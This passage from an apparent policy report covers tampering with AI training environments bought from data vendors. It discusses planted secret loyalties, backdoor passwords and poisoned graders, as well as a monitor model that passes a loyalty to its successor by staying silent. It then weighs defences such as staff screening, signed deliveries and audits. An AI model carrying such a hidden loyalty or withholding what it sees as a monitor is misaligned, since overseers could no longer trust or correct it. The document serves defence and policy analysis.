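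The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was also narrow. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when and how to help its principal. An experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite gives some reason to think a broad loyalty could take less data than the narrow one did. In that experiment, a model learned both a trigger and a bad behavior although neither appeared in its training data.

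If instilling a loyalty does take tens of thousands of examples, very few vendors could supply them. Even if a customer bought 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, every task for more than a month would have to be material for the loyalty. The examples were also meant for a model to imitate, and a grader can't supply examples of that kind.

An attacker with an accomplice at the developer could plant something simpler. Forethought describes a password that makes a model obey any instruction that follows it. The accomplice could use it to make the model help plant a loyalty in its successors, and could also take over the AI monitors that are supposed to report this. Guo and colleagues' backdoor, which took 200 tasks, is a limited version of this password. Forethought considers the password much less worrying than a loyalty but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

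### Whether an attacker would wait

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that an attacker would probably wait until AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. Until then, the attacker would have to plant the loyalty again in each new model and risk discovery each time. Banerjee also names superhuman persuasion and control of robots as abilities that could make a loyalty catastrophic, but expects automated research to come first.

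In late 2026, models do much of the work at AI developers, but people still direct it. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. But a month later, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

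Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

On this evidence, AI has not yet reached Banerjee's threshold. But a model may not need to be able to do research alone to pass on a loyalty. Models already write training tasks, grade answers and read training records, and copying a known method of poisoning is easier than inventing a new way to train. At Anthropic, the best existing model monitors the training of the next one, so a monitor with that loyalty could help pass it on just by not reporting what it saw. It would still have to get past the other safeguards and the people who check its work.

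Banerjee's argument also applies only to loyalties. A state that wants flaws in American software, or a criminal who wants access to computers, has no reason to wait for automated research. Even an attacker who plans to plant a loyalty later might place people at vendors now, before the vendors improve their screening.

Waiting could also hurt an attacker who depends on a vendor. Developers buy environments because they can't yet make enough good ones themselves, but AI systems that can do most of a developer's research could probably build most of its environments too. By the time a loyalty becomes most valuable, the developer may no longer buy much from vendors.

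## What buyers and governments could require of vendors

Developers that buy environments can write security terms into their contracts, and governments can make some of those terms law. How useful each term is depends on whether the tampering comes from a bribed contractor, a dishonest vendor or a hacker.

### Screening the people who write tasks

Andrew Draganov wants the law to require security screening at data vendors as soon as possible. The United States already has a security clearance process, and Draganov thinks legislation or an executive order could extend it to vendors fairly easily.

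The main objection to screening people is that it does not stop malicious software. The malware that reached Mercor came inside a package the company installed, and fully screened staff would have installed it too.

Screening would also exclude many contractors. Some live in countries where an American agency would struggle to check their records, and American clearances normally go only to citizens. Others work part-time for a few weeks, and a doctor who writes ten tasks on evenings and weekends would probably not wait months for approval.

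It is unclear how much losing these people would hurt. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue, so any new restriction might reduce supply. But they also quote a founder who thought experts were fairly easy to find and hard to manage. If that is right, vendors could replace many of the people they lost, at least in fields with plenty of qualified workers.

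Supporters of screening can reply that it would still raise the price of bribery. A contractor would want more money to risk losing a clearance and all the work that depends on it. Screening should also remove some of the people who are easiest to bribe, such as those with large debts. The attacker would then have to approach more people, any of whom might report the attempt. A state could afford higher bribes, but it would have more reason to worry about being reported.

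Identity checks would make it harder for people to get work under false names. But vendors would have to repeat the checks, because a contractor can pass one and then rent out the account.

A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit with less burden. It would cover only people who can alter many tasks at once, namely those who maintain shared grading code, run the systems that release deliveries, or own the company. Freelancers who write a task a week would be exempt. The rule would affect a small part of a large vendor's workforce but nearly everyone at a nine-person startup.

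### Building in-house and buying exclusively

A developer that builds its own environments doesn't have to trust a vendor, and the work falls under its own access controls and staff checks. Developers already build some environments themselves to save money and keep their plans secret.

But doing the work in-house also gives more people inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think attacks from inside may succeed more often, because insiders can study the filters meant to catch poisoned data. A developer that hired thousands of people to write tasks would have to keep most of them away from those filters. In-house work often relies on outside contractors anyway, as OpenAI's does.

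Developers would also find it hard to build enough tasks in-house. An engineer at Mechanize spends about a week on a task. At that pace, a developer that wanted 500,000 tasks a year would need about 10,000 engineers. Many tasks are simpler than Mechanize's, so the real number would be lower, but still large. Kourabi and Patel write that developers have outsourced much of the work of copying websites because it takes a lot of routine engineering and can be slow for them.

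In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai writes that some developers keep their own environments and ask vendors for tool calls, grading criteria and reward functions that fit their specifications. This limits how much vendor code the developer has to run, but the vendor still controls the grader, which determines what the model learns. It would be safer for the developer to write the grader and buy the simulated world. Even that would not be completely safe, since Rathbun and colleagues planted backdoors in game-playing agents by controlling only the simulator.

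An exclusive contract, under which a vendor sells a task to only one developer, keeps a poisoned task from reaching that developer's competitors. Their models then remain useful for checking the affected model.

Exclusivity gives the buyer itself little protection. It may even leave the buyer worse off, because no other customer will examine the same task and find the fault, and an attacker can be sure whose model the task will reach. Exclusivity is also expensive. A researcher at a newer AI company told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. If a $400,000 contract became exclusive at four to five times the price, the buyer would pay an extra $1.2–1.6 million. At $100 an hour, Mercor's top advertised rate for reviewers, the same money would pay for at least 12,000 hours of review, enough to read 80,000 rollouts at nine minutes each.

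### Signed deliveries with a named author

The most detailed official advice on tracing training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organizations digitally sign the original version of a dataset, and that anyone who later changes it sign the change. The signatures go into a ledger that allows new entries but no deletions, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. The advice explicitly covers data used for fine-tuning and other post-training.

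A vendor could sign every instruction, grader and simulated document in its environments and record who wrote or edited each one. If the developer later found a poisoned task, it could look up everything else the same person had worked on and withdraw it. Without such a record, it would have to suspect the whole delivery. After a break-in, the vendor could compare its files with the signed versions to see whether the intruder had changed any.

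A signature shows where a file came from, but the file may still be harmful. A bribed contractor would sign a poisoned task just as they would sign a clean one, and in October LiteLLM's own release system signed malware. Dishonest owners could also invent an edit history. Inventing one would be harder if the developer or a third party received a copy of each ledger entry as soon as someone made it.

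An author's name on a file is only as reliable as the vendor's identity checks. AI models now write many of the files, so the named author would often have to be the person who approved them.

Naming authors also creates risks for contractors. Vendors have already failed to protect contractors' personal data, and a list of who writes tasks for which developer would be very useful to someone looking for people to bribe. A vendor could instead give each contractor a permanent number and reveal the name only during an investigation. The developer could still use the numbers to group tasks by author.

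NSA and its partners also advise buyers to "strongly consider" asking data suppliers for a formal certification that their systems contain no known compromised data. A vendor that had missed any tampering could sign this honestly. The certification would be more useful against a vendor that knew about the tampering, because it would help the buyer prove that the vendor had lied.

### Notice of breaches and outside audits

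Mercor's letter to contractors dealt with their stolen personal information, but a developer needs to know whether the intruder could change tasks. A contract could require the vendor to tell the developer this within a day or two and to hold back new deliveries until it had checked them. A developer that buys 50,000 tasks a month would receive more than 11,000 during a week's delay.

Vendors have a reason to resist a requirement to report breaches, since Meta stopped working with Mercor after Mercor was breached. The first reports after a break-in are also often wrong. LiteLLM's own notice, for example, gave two very different periods of danger. A contract could therefore let the vendor correct its first notice without a penalty.

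Several competing developers may use the same vendor, which gives the developers a reason to share warnings. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up a center where developers and national security agencies exchange information about threats. The center would be more useful if it also included vendors, which their proposal leaves out. The incidents at Irregular show the value of such exchanges, because Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI disclosed a problem.

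Outside audits are one of the few remedies that could work against poisoning by a vendor's owners. Signatures, edit histories and breach notices all depend on the owners' honesty, while an auditor can interview staff and inspect the systems. One audit could also serve all of a vendor's customers. But an auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, and any auditor would have to see tasks that developers want to keep secret. An audit would also miss any bribe that came after it.

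Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the government organize exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models. One such exercise could go through a vendor. With the agreement of managers at both the vendor and the buyer, the testers would slip harmless but suspicious tasks into a delivery, see whether any reviewer noticed, and remove the tasks before training. Nobody has published a detection rate for poisoned tasks at a real vendor, and this would be a fairly cheap way to measure one.

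### Running purchased code offline

A developer can run a vendor's code on machines that have no connection to the internet. The code then can't send out secrets or receive new instructions, and the vendor can't alter a simulated website after the developer has approved it. An offline environment also has to arrive with all its software included, so it can't download a malicious update, as many of LiteLLM's users did. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the training and testing of its frontier models into offline environments. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the move as a response to a series of incidents.

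Running environments offline protects the developer's computers much better than it protects the model, because a poisoned grader works just as well without internet access. It could also make developers more dependent on vendors. A model that can't visit real websites needs copies of them, and developers would probably buy many of those copies.

### Whether existing rules reach vendors

No existing rule appears to require AI developers' vendors to protect the tasks they supply against tampering. The advice from NSA and its partners is not binding and is mainly for organizations that use AI, such as federal agencies, defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. A developer could still write that advice into its contracts with vendors.

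In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. It therefore doesn't cover companies that only sell environments.

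The chapter does affect vendors indirectly. Its measures against insider threats include checking training data for tampering, which would presumably cover purchased tasks, though the chapter gives no method. They also include background checks on employees and contractors who could access a model's unreleased weights or the systems that control that access. People who write tasks at a vendor normally have no such access, so a developer can follow the code without screening the people Draganov is worried about.

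California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 also regulates developers, but only those that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes. All covered developers must report certain serious incidents to the state. A theft of tasks from a vendor would not by itself count as such an incident. Poisoning probably does not count as an unauthorized change to the weights either, because the developer's own authorized training makes the change.

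The newest set of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says each company should have four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other layers. This description does not mention suppliers.

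The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies have since agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
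| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also describes self-policing as one of the accord's basic terms.

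The accord could still cover vendors if the companies chose to interpret it that way. A bad grader can change a model's alignment during training, so an auditor could reasonably ask who wrote and checked the graders. But the companies hire the auditors and write their own minimum standards, so they could satisfy all four layers without examining any supplier.

Banerjee and Aarne want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, to produce voluntary security guidelines for all of AI development. Developers could then require vendors to follow a common standard, so vendors wouldn't have to meet different demands from each customer. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced systems to avoid burdening smaller companies. This leaves out developers that adapt an existing model with a single vendor's dataset, though their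 models may be the easiest to poison.

### Who would pay

Vendors would initially pay for screening, signatures and audits, but would probably pass much of the cost on to developers, who can afford it. Using a cheap task costs about $2,600 ($200 for the task and about $2,400 for computing power), so an extra hour of review at $100 would add about 4%. For 500,000 tasks, the extra review would cost $50 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of qualified reviewers could be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

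Small vendors would find fixed costs harder to bear. An audit that would be a minor expense for Mercor could be a serious one for a startup with one customer, so strict rules might push developers toward a few large vendors. Large vendors would have better security, but a break-in at one of them would affect more tasks. A developer could avoid some of this concentration by paying for audits of its smaller suppliers.

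Some contractors would lose work because of the country they live in, and others would have to give more personal information to companies that might leak it. These harms wouldn't appear in anyone's budget. If the government used its own clearance process, taxpayers would help pay to protect private companies' products.

### What buyers have changed since spring 2026

Developers have changed how they check and run environments more than how they buy them. Anthropic now requires all its training environments to follow an agreed specification, recertifies repaired ones before reuse, and blocks outbound traffic by default. It introduced these measures mainly because of faulty environments and the behavior of its own models. According to a secondhand report, it paused purchases from vendors, also because of poor quality.

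Meta made the clearest change to its purchasing when it stopped working with Mercor, while OpenAI kept its projects there going.

No leading developer appears to have announced that it requires vendors to screen their staff, name the author of each task or report break-ins within a fixed time, though private contracts may include such terms. Anthropic could add some of them fairly easily, because its environments already have to meet a specification, which could also require an author's number and signature.
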